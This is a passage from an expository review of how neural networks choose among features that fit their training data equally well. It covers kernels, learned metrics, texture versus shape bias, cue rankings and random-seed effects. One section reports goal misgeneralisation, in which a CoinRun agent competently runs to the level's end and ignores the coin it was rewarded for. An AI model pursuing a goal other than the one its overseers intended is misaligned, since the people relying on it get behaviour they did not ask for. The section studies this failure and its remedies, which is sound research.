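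*K*(*x*, *x*′) = colour × colour′ + shape × shape′.

The red circle is (2, −1). Its kernel value with the red square is 4 − 1 = 3, and with the blue circle it is −4 + 1 = −3. The red square's kernel value is 5 with itself and −5 with the blue circle.

With both weights at zero, the shortfalls are +1 for the red square and −1 for the blue circle. The first step raises the red circle's score by η × (3 + 3) = 6η and the red square's by η × (5 + 5) = 10η. The two shortfalls shrink together, so the ratio of 6 to 10 holds at every later step. When the red square reaches its target of 1, the red circle has a score of 0.6, so the model labels it A, according to its colour. If we give shape the scale of 2 and colour the scale of 1, the same arithmetic gives the red circle a score of −0.6, and the model labels it according to its shape.

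The final weights are (0.4, 0.2), which have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit both examples. This also happens beyond the toy example. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) includes a proof that gradient descent on a fixed kernel, starting from zero weights and with small enough steps, ends at the standard kernel regression solution.

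The choice of optimiser also affects the result. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Here it would move both weights by equal amounts, because the colour gradient is always twice the shape gradient and the division removes that factor. The weights would end at (⅓, ⅓) and the red circle would score 0.33, so it would still be labelled A, but with about half the margin.

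### When the measure changes during training

*K* is constant in a linear model, but in a network with hidden layers it depends on the current parameters, so it usually changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved an exception for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. As the layers become infinitely wide, *K* approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the random starting weights, and it stays constant throughout training. Roughly speaking, with so many weights, each one has to move only a tiny distance to fit the data, so the gradients barely change.

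According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), the error of a sufficiently wide network on new data is close to that of the corresponding fixed-kernel method. The designer of such a network therefore fixes what counts as similar before training begins. The training examples determine what the network learns, while the kernel determines how that learning extends to new inputs and which parts of the pattern the network learns fastest.

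Networks of ordinary size can behave differently. Give the colour-and-shape model a second layer, so that

score = *u*<sub>c</sub>*v*<sub>c</sub> × colour + *u*<sub>s</sub>*v*<sub>s</sub> × shape.

It can express exactly the same functions as before, but its kernel is now

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = (*u*<sub>c</sub>² + *v*<sub>c</sub>²) × colour × colour′ + (*u*<sub>s</sub>² + *v*<sub>s</sub>²) × shape × shape′.

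The more the model already uses colour, the more a shared colour counts in the next step. If the scales stay at 2 and 1, all four weights start at 0.01 and the training steps are very small, the product *u*<sub>c</sub>*v*<sub>c</sub> ends near 0.497 and *u*<sub>s</sub>*v*<sub>s</sub> near 0.007. The two bracketed factors in the kernel start out equal, but colour's ends about 70 times as large as shape's. The red circle now scores 0.99, compared with 0.6 in the single-layer model, because this model relies almost entirely on colour, while the single-layer model only moderately favoured it.

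Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a general account of how networks reweight features in this way. The first layer of a network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights *W*. After that multiplication, the squared distance between two inputs is

(*x* − *x*′)<sup>T</sup> *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* (*x* − *x*′),

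so *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* says how much a difference in each input property counts. It is a learned metric, the network's own weighting of respects.

They hypothesise that this matrix becomes proportional to the average gradient outer product. For one training input, the gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input number while the parameters stay fixed. Multiplying these rates together in pairs fills a square table, and averaging the tables over the training set gives the average gradient outer product. Each diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input number. For the single-layer fit above, the sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the diagonal entries are 0.16 and 0.04, and colour outweighs shape by four to one. If the hypothesis is right, networks stretch the directions that already affect their output most.

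The evidence for it is good, within limits. In networks with five hidden layers, the median correlation between the two matrices after training was above 0.85 across 121 classification tasks with tabular data. In the first layer of networks classifying photographs of faces, the correlation was at least 0.97 on four tasks. The proof covers only special cases, such as networks trained one layer at a time with weights starting at zero, and the experiments used fully connected networks, not the architectures behind current language models.

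Radhakrishnan and colleagues isolated the effect of the changing metric by training two networks to detect glasses in photographs, with the first layer of one frozen at its random starting values. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the network that could change its first layer came to give more weight to the pixels around the glasses and made far fewer errors on new faces.

In another experiment, the metric kept changing after the network had nearly fitted the training data. The training set had 500 aeroplanes and 53 trucks, and each picture contained a small star, black or white depending on the class. The network soon classified almost all the training pictures correctly, but its accuracy on new pictures stayed near 80 per cent. With further training, the star's pixels gained weight in the metric and accuracy on new pictures rose to 99.38 per cent, a late jump that researchers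 call grokking.

The learned metric can also predict what will happen when somebody interferes with the input, which is a harder test than a correlation between matrices. A network trained to detect lipstick was right on 90.79 per cent of test photographs, but its metric gave the most weight to the eyes. The experimenters pasted one person's lips onto every face, and accuracy fell by 3.66 points. When they pasted one person's eyes instead, it fell by 27.22. (People who wear lipstick are presumably more likely to wear eye make-up too.)

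The same matrix can be calculated for any model whose output varies smoothly with its input. Kernel machines ordinarily use a fixed measure of similarity, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the matrix to let them learn one. Their program fits the kernel machine, calculates the matrix, uses it as the new weighting in the kernel and fits again. This method matched or beat the best methods of the time on two collections of tabular problems without using a neural network.

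### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *b* and the *a*<sub>*i*</sub> are fixed numbers. Every small training step changes a network's output by a sum of this form, so it is tempting to add up the steps and say the same about the finished network. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, did so. In the limit of infinitely small steps he obtained

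*f*(*x*) = *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *K*<sub>path</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is the untrained network and *K*<sub>path</sub> is the total of *K* over training. Each *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the average shortfall on example *i*, weighted towards the moments when that example was most similar to *x*. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect store their training examples and match new inputs against them. He also thought this cast doubt on the common view that they succeed by discovering new representations of the data.

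The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion is much stronger than the formula supports. In a real kernel machine the *a*<sub>*i*</sub> are the same for every input. Here they depend on *x*, as Domingos notes in a remark after the proof, so almost any function can be written in this form. For example, given any function *g*, a kernel that is never zero and a single training example *x*<sub>1</sub>, we can set *a*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *g*(*x*) / *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>), and then *a*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) equals *g*(*x*). The theorem's content is therefore in its derivation, not in the final expression.

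Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, raise the same objection and add that the step sizes used in practice introduce significant error. They derive an exact version that follows the actual steps and is, in general, a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the slope of the loss never changes. For classifiers, they meet this condition by treating the final conversion of scores into log-probabilities as part of the network, which moves the information about the network's remaining error into the kernel.

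Even an exact formula wouldn't settle whether the similarity explains anything, because calculating this kernel requires first training the network and recording its parameters at every step. Such a similarity measure is a product of learning, much as Murphy and Medin thought that similarity between members of a category was partly a product of the category.

An experiment by Courtois and colleagues shows how easily reasoning about similarity can become circular. They trained a small network to separate points on a circle from points near its centre. A linear classifier failed on the raw coordinates but separated the two groups perfectly when given the lists ∇*f*(*x*) from the trained network. But they also prove that if a network's last layer is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the numbers in ∇*f*(*x*). A linear classifier that does as well as the network must therefore exist, whatever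 the network has learned.

A trained network's kernel can still show which features the network uses, if researchers check it against other evidence. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, did this with networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock). Earlier researchers had found that such networks solve the problem with particular periodic functions of the numbers. Lin found that the kernel's main directions lined up with those functions, and that the alignment grew fastest near the onset of grokking. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the kernel's main directions matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than a standard analysis of the model's internal activity did. Explaining why training arrived at those features requires studying the kernel at the start of training and how it changed.

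### Rules and stored examples

Kernels allow generalisation by rule as well as by comparison with examples, although Domingos's picture suggests that networks only do the latter. Dasgupta and colleagues devised a test that distinguishes the two. Adding blue circles to a training set of red and blue squares makes a learner less certain about a red circle if it goes by overall resemblance, but not if it has found the colour rule.

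Suppose the similarity of two items is 1 if they are identical, and each difference in colour or shape multiplies it by some factor. Kernel regression then gives these scores for the red circle, with positive scores meaning A:

| Colour difference multiplies similarity by | Shape difference multiplies similarity by | Score with squares only | Score with blue circles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
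| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both rows describe the same method of comparing new items with stored ones. The method behaves like a learner that goes by examples when it weights the features evenly, and as if it had the rule "red things are A" when it nearly ignores shape. Training that changes the metric can shift a network from one behaviour to the other, as it did in the two-layer model.

Dasgupta and colleagues reported that the standard networks they tested on more realistic data strongly preferred some features over others, and generalised more by examples than by rules. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, applied the same kind of test to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer can learn either from training examples, which change its weights, or from examples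 placed in its input, which leave the weights unchanged.

Small transformers trained on artificial stimuli generalised in a mostly rule-like way from their weights and in a mostly example-based way from their input. Models pretrained on natural language generalised in a rule-like way from their input too, and larger models did so more strongly. Chan and colleagues suspected that the structure of language was responsible, since a few words in a sentence often determine what matters. In support of this, they found that pretraining small transformers on artificial data with a similar structure made them more rule-like. So architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model follows rules or examples.

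Courtois and colleagues studied a task in which a network receives the outline of a shape and must fill in the inside. The task can be solved exactly by scanning each row from left to right, counting the outline pixels passed so far and filling wherever the count is odd. A standard image network was almost 100 per cent accurate on shapes like those in training, but on a more intricate outline its answer overlapped with the right one by only 51 per cent.

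They then simplified the task to single rows of 128 pixels and designed a network that could represent the rule exactly with a width of only 2. But at widths below 8, gradient descent never found the rule unless the weights started very close to it. At widths of 8 or more, it did. One such network, trained only on rows with 10 outline pixels, had an error of about one in ten million on rows with 20. Enlarging just one filter made training fail again.

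Courtois and colleagues see the failures as support for Domingos, because a kernel machine should do badly far from its training examples. But Domingos's theorem also applies to the networks that learned the rule and followed it well beyond their training data, so it can't explain why only some networks failed.

### Comparing networks' similarity with people's

Human judgements offer an outside standard for a network's measure of similarity. Most studies compare them with the closeness of a network's embeddings (the lists of numbers in one of its late layers) or with ratings requested from a model, rather than with *K*. Closeness between embeddings bears on generalisation in one common case. If training adjusts only the weights of a final linear layer, *K* is the dot product of the two inputs' embeddings. A model's ratings have no such guaranteed link with how it would generalise.

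Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked several models that handle both images and text to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs among 360 photographs of rocks, on a scale from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to build a space in which similar rocks lie close together, rotated and stretched it to fit a space built from human ratings, and compared the two one dimension at a time. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.86 for grain size but only 0.32 for red against green. When they gave the model's space ten dimensions instead of eight, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so the information was there but had less influence on the ratings. Sanders and colleagues point out that people and models can share the same dimensions and weight them differently. Such a difference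 in weighting decides between colour and shape for the red circle.

They also put these spaces into a standard psychological model, which classifies an item by its similarity to stored examples, to predict how people sort rocks into ten categories. The spaces from GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than the space built from human ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy and helps explain this result.

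A single space can't be the whole story for people anyway, since their judgements shift with context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used data in which people had judged images with a reference image in view. Shown a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, with a deer as the reference, people picked the canoe as the odd one out. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog, grouping the canoe with the cart as vehicles. Born and colleagues replaced the fixed comparison with

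*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup> *A*<sub>*c*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *x*<sub>*j*</sub> are (slightly adjusted) embeddings and a small network calculates the matrix *A*<sub>*c*</sub> from the reference image *c*. This improved the prediction of people's choices by up to 15 per cent, and the deer now led the model to the canoe. Context here does what Medin and colleagues said comparison does for people, changing which respects count. The model learned how to do it from the human choices themselves, so it describes the shift without explaining where it comes from.

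*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network can arrive at human-like similarity without copying human judgements. The model trained on thousands of short tasks, in each of which it had to infer a hidden concept, such as "fabric items" or "small animals", from a few images. It received the images as embeddings from one of four existing networks and applied a single linear map to them, which can do little more than reweight and mix their dimensions. After training, the remapped embeddings predicted human choices in over 4.6 million odd-one-out judgements better than the originals did, for all four networks. They also better accounted for how people learn new categories, though in a task with rewards they helped for only two of the four networks.

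Having to work out each task afresh seems to have mattered, because a model that learned the same tasks with a fixed output for each one usually matched people less well. The choice of tasks seems to have mattered too, since concepts at the level of textures and object parts produced less human-like similarity than concepts like "small animals". The concepts came from CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, so human categories had already influenced the tasks. Still, the result fits the luggage example well. A learner that must serve many purposes, without knowing which comes next, ends up with a similarity measure closer to that of people, who are in the same position.

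Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Using Contrastive Learning with Generative Similarity to Learn Spaces*, specify by hand which features should count towards similarity. They define the similarity of two items as the probability that one process produced both, divided by the probability that two independently chosen processes did. For four-sided figures, each process is a combination of regularities such as parallel sides, equal sides and right angles. Earlier experiments had found that people spot an odd figure more easily when the others are regular, but that monkeys and a standard image network do not. Training the network to reproduce the new similarity measure gave it a human-like bias towards regular shapes. The method needs a theory of the processes, so it works where psychologists already know which features people use to judge similarity.

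In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) examined whether any of this helps a system learn what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each action was and how similar pairs of them were. They also obtained similarities from 16 embedding models and four GPT models. Each set of similarities served as the fixed kernel of a simple learning program. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions, received a score based on the human moral rating and updated its predictions. It trained on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 with no further learning.

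The more closely a kernel matched human similarity judgements, the higher the program's average score and the fewer immoral actions it chose, both during practice and on the new actions. A simulation by Wynn and colleagues supports the idea that the closer match caused the better performance. They started with similarities based directly on made-up moral scores and corrupted them by varying amounts. Performance fell as the corruption grew, and past a certain point the program did worse than one that used no similarities at all. Their theory also predicts that errors in the similarities between practised and new actions do more harm than errors in those among practised actions, and the results with human ratings agreed.

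The benefit held for most of ten human values, including honesty and fairness, but not for judging how difficult an action would be. There, closer agreement with human similarity made no significant difference on new actions, which Wynn and colleagues suggest is because difficulty depends too much on the individual. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the program's similarities were fixed, whereas a network can change its own during training. As a control, the researchers also rewarded the program for the number of characters in an action's description. Human similarity was no longer the best kernel for this task, and a kernel based on length did well, though it had been useless for learning the values.

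## Which features do networks prefer when several fit the training data equally well?

The scale of the inputs determined whether the two-weight model generalised along colour or shape. Nobody can work out a full-sized network's preferences by hand, so researchers measure them, mostly with conflict tests. They either train a network on data in which several features predict the answer equally well, or use one already trained on photographs.

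### Texture and shape in photographs

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the view, once held by many researchers, that image networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They collected pictures of objects and pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, and kept only those that all four networks classified correctly. From these they made a set of 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin, that became the standard benchmark for conflicts between shape and texture.

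People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent matched the shape. On the same measure, the networks ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many later experiments also used, scored 22.1 per cent.

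The same architecture can learn to classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape score was 81 per cent. They also trained a network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five predictions included the right category for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs, but only 10 per cent of the repainted ones when they trained and tested it on those. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using overall shape.

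Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the source of networks' preference for texture in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design did not prevent them from using overall shape.

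The researchers then turned to the way people train networks on ImageNet. The usual procedure shows the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. A small piece often loses the outline of the object but keeps its texture. Using the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Random distortions of colour, blur and noise also raised it, and the effects added up:

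| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape score | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| standard, with random pieces | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| pieces cover at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

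The last network's choices still weren't close to people's. They matched the shape in 38 per cent of the conflict images, the texture in 23 per cent, and neither in the rest. The network had also lost over five points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Changing the architecture or the training objective usually had less effect. Hermann and colleagues found that a version of ResNet-50 scored 23.2 per cent, while one that used attention (the mechanism behind transformers) instead of convolution scored 20.2 per cent. Four ways of training ResNet-50 without category labels gave scores between 14.4 and 37.0 per cent. The highest score came from a method that also distorts the images, and a network trained with labels and the same distortions scored 40.4 per cent.

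The networks that classified images by texture still encoded shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict an image's shape or texture from the activity in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It was correct 77.9 per cent of the time for shape and 65.6 per cent for texture, even though AlexNet itself mostly classified images by texture.

### Texture and shape in newer models

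Recent work has confirmed that standard networks prefer texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks like ResNet-50 typically favour texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) confirms that training can change this preference, using a regime modelled on the development of human sight.

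Language also seems to push networks towards shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks still relied mainly on texture, while those trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape. The experiment used new conflict images based on TinyImageNet, a smaller data set, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the 95.9 per cent for people. Vision-language models can also learn a new category from a few examples in their input. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found that how these models generalise from the examples depends on whether the examples are given as images or as text, so a single shape score may not describe the models well.

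The measured size of the preference depends partly on the test images. In the original ones, the conflicting texture fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the texture from the background moved ordinary networks' scores towards shape about as much as training on repainted photographs does. Kim and colleagues found that the borrowed texture sometimes also includes recognisable outlines of the object it came from, so a network that answers "elephant" may be responding to a piece of elephant shape. The preference of conventionally trained convolutional networks for texture is well established, but these problems make its size doubtful.

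### Cues that agree perfectly

Nobody knows exactly how well shape and texture each predict the category in ImageNet, so networks trained on it might prefer texture only because it is the better predictor. Experimenters can rule this out by building data sets in which each feature alone gives the right answer.

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained small fully connected networks on black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Each training image contained two cues to its class, and each cue used 27 pixels. One cue was a scatter of dots, either spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corners. The other was a set of three symbols: one plus and two crosses, two pluses and one cross, or three pluses. The researchers then tested the networks on each cue alone.

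A network with one hidden layer of 100 units was right on 96 per cent of the images with only dots, but on those with only symbols it was right 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of network reached 100 per cent on the symbols when it trained on them alone, but it needed about 850 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the dots.

Testing one cue at a time can mislead, because an image with only half the usual marks may confuse a network for that reason alone. Wolnitza and Dellen also tested the network on images in which the dots indicated the wrong class 23 per cent of the time. It got 76 per cent right, about what it would get by always following the dots. Networks with up to ten hidden layers gave similar results.

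Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether the preferences of larger image networks could be predicted before training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Decoders could read all three features from untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

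They then trained networks on images in which two features agreed perfectly and both predicted the label. When the features were colour and shape, a decoder could read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but it read shape less well from some layers than before training. When they were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. In both architectures, colour was therefore easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture, as in the untrained networks.

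Decoding measures what information a network's layers contain, which may differ from the information its output depends on. For example, the layers of AlexNet trained on ImageNet contained more information about shape than texture, but the network classified images by texture. Hermann and Lampinen also measured both in networks trained on strings of ones and zeros. The harder feature could be decoded only when the network relied on it, while the easier one could be decoded even when that feature predicted nothing. Poor decoding is therefore better evidence that a network ignores a feature than good decoding is that it uses one.

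### A ranking of several cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured the outputs directly and compared up to four cues at once. Their images showed simple figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation, with three values of each. In training, the four always varied together, so every figure of the first colour also had the first shape, size and orientation. They then tested the networks on all the combinations and scored the answers four times, each time treating a different cue as correct. A network that classifies only by colour scores 100 per cent when colour counts as correct and 33 per cent when any other cue does, because colour agrees with each other cue in a third of the combinations.

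The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which takes image patches as input), each from ten random starts. Colour scored near 100 per cent in all three. In the fully connected network and the transformer, the other cues stayed at 33 per cent. The convolutional network also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead.

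The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the same label during training. All three architectures favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these cues accounted for the networks' perfect score on ordinary test faces, and the researchers suspected that the networks were using another, unlabelled cue. Conflict tests can miss a cue that the experimenter hasn't considered, as the rats in the maze illustrated.

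Such a ranking also depends on the values the experimenter chooses for each cue. The figures were white, red, green or blue, which are very easy to tell apart. Similar shades of grey would presumably have ranked lower, just as colour ranked below shape in the two-weight model when colour's numbers were smaller.

### The agent whose coin never moved

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its parameters so that it collects more of them. Several rules can fit the same rewards, just as several can fit the same labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The levels varied, but in training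 the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Getting stuck would have been an ordinary failure of skill.

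The number of coins collected is a misleading measure, because an agent running to the right will hit many of them by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin may have had some influence on their agent's behaviour.

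"Reach the end" could mean moving right or going to the end wall. To find out which the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, so it was following the direction. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect. The two networks therefore relied on different features, and neither relied on the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

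Another of their experiments resembles the red circle case. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem, which matched the original line's colour but not its shape, in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

More varied training can correct the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the game. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area during training.

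Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Their method compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the reward's old location had a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had lost its way. The method needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which makes it impractical in larger environments.

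### Random seeds

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. The data, architecture and training method can't explain why two networks that differ only in their seeds generalise differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this kind of underspecification makes machine learning models harder to trust.

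In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs began with the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

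The researchers then tested the 100 models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Some models therefore followed the shared words every time, while others often took word order into account, though none did so reliably. The models performed much alike on most of the other kinds of sentence in the same test.

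The runs also seem to fall into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the same 100 models, which tested whether one model's parameters could be gradually changed into another's without the loss rising along the way. This was generally possible when both models relied on shared words or when both did better, but not when the pair had one of each.

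Differences between seeds on an ordinary test can come partly from the limited number of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT on a different language task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but on an unlimited test it would have been about 0.21. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the variation reflected real differences between the trained models. The range of 66 points on McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences is much too wide to be explained by the limited number of test examples.

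### What is regular across architectures

For a given data set, different architectures usually prefer the same features. The most preferred cue was the same across the three kinds of network that Scimeca and colleagues trained, and across the two that Hermann and Lampinen compared. Architecture had more effect on how exclusively a network relied on that cue. For example, one convolutional network also used size and shape.

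Feature rankings don't carry over from one data set to another. Networks preferred colour with the simple figures and in the maze, but Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on ImageNet preferred shape to colour. Networks trained on ImageNet also preferred texture to shape, yet texture was the hardest feature to read from networks trained on Hermann and Lampinen's images. A statement such as "neural networks prefer colour" is therefore incomplete without a description of the data, including how distinct the colours and shapes were.

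How much results vary across seeds seems to depend on how closely matched the features are. When the dots and symbols predicted the class equally well, the networks strongly preferred the dots, and results barely varied between runs. When Wolnitza and Dellen made the dots less reliable, results for some of their ten-layer networks varied widely, with accuracy on the symbols averaging 42 per cent and a standard error of 9 percentage points over five runs. The BERT results would fit this pattern if shared words and word order were closely matched, but nobody has shown that they were.

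Architecture may also affect how consistently a network favours the same rule across training runs. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with six types of network, each trained 100 times on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types favoured the same rule in every run, while others strongly favoured one rule in some runs and the other in the rest.

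## Why does gradient training favour some features over others?

The two-weight model relied on colour because colour had the larger numbers. It is less obvious why networks learned dots more easily than symbols, or why several architectures preferred colour to shape. Researchers have proposed several mutually compatible explanations. Some concern which features a network learns first and how that affects its learning of the others. Other explanations concern the functions that fit the data, since some of these functions have shorter descriptions or result from more parameter settings than others.

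### Speed

Suppose the two-weight model trains on all four coloured shapes, with colour coded as ±2 and shape as ±1. The target score is 2 for the red square, −2 for the blue circle and 0 for the other two, so colour and shape contribute equally to the target. The model's error has a colour part, which is the same for all red items and opposite for all blue ones, and a shape part, which works the same way for squares and circles. Each training step shrinks both parts without mixing them. An error pattern that shrinks without mixing with others is an eigenvector of the kernel, and its eigenvalue determines how fast it shrinks. If the loss is an average over the four items, the eigenvalues are 4 for colour and 1 for shape, the squares of their scales.

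With squared error, a fixed kernel and very small steps, the fraction of the error left along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ after time *t* is

*e*<sup>−ηλ*t*</sup>,

where η is the learning rate. When η*t* reaches 0.5, 14 per cent of the colour error remains (*e*<sup>−2</sup>) and 61 per cent of the shape error (*e*<sup>−0.5</sup>). The red circle then scores 0.86 − 0.39 = 0.47 instead of its target of 0, because the model has learned more about colour than about shape. By the time η*t* reaches 3, its score has fallen to 0.05.

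Speed therefore explains the order in which a model learns features, but not always which one it ends up relying on. Here the training data includes the red circle and blue square, and training on them eventually corrects the model's early reliance on colour. If colour and shape always agree, as they did in the earlier examples, no training example corrects that reliance.

A feature can also have a large eigenvalue because it is common. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study a linear network whose training data fall into round (Gaussian) clusters. Most of the data belong to clusters where a shortcut works, such as waterbirds photographed on water. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the direction towards cluster *k* has eigenvalue

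σ² + π<sub>*k*</sub>*m*<sub>*k*</sub>²,

where π<sub>*k*</sub> is the cluster's share of the data, *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. The network therefore learns the direction of a large cluster faster than that of a small one. (An eigenfunction, as in the paper's title, is an eigenvector for a continuous range of inputs.)

The large cluster can also keep more influence after training. With squared error, the final weight on its direction has size

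π<sub>*k*</sub>*m*<sub>*k*</sub> / (σ² + π<sub>*k*</sub>*m*<sub>*k*</sub>²).

If two clusters, both at distance 1, contain 90 and 10 per cent of the data, a variance of 0.1 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.5. With a variance of 0.001, both weights are about 0.99 or more. An imbalance in the data therefore affects the finished model only if the examples within a cluster differ noticeably from one another.

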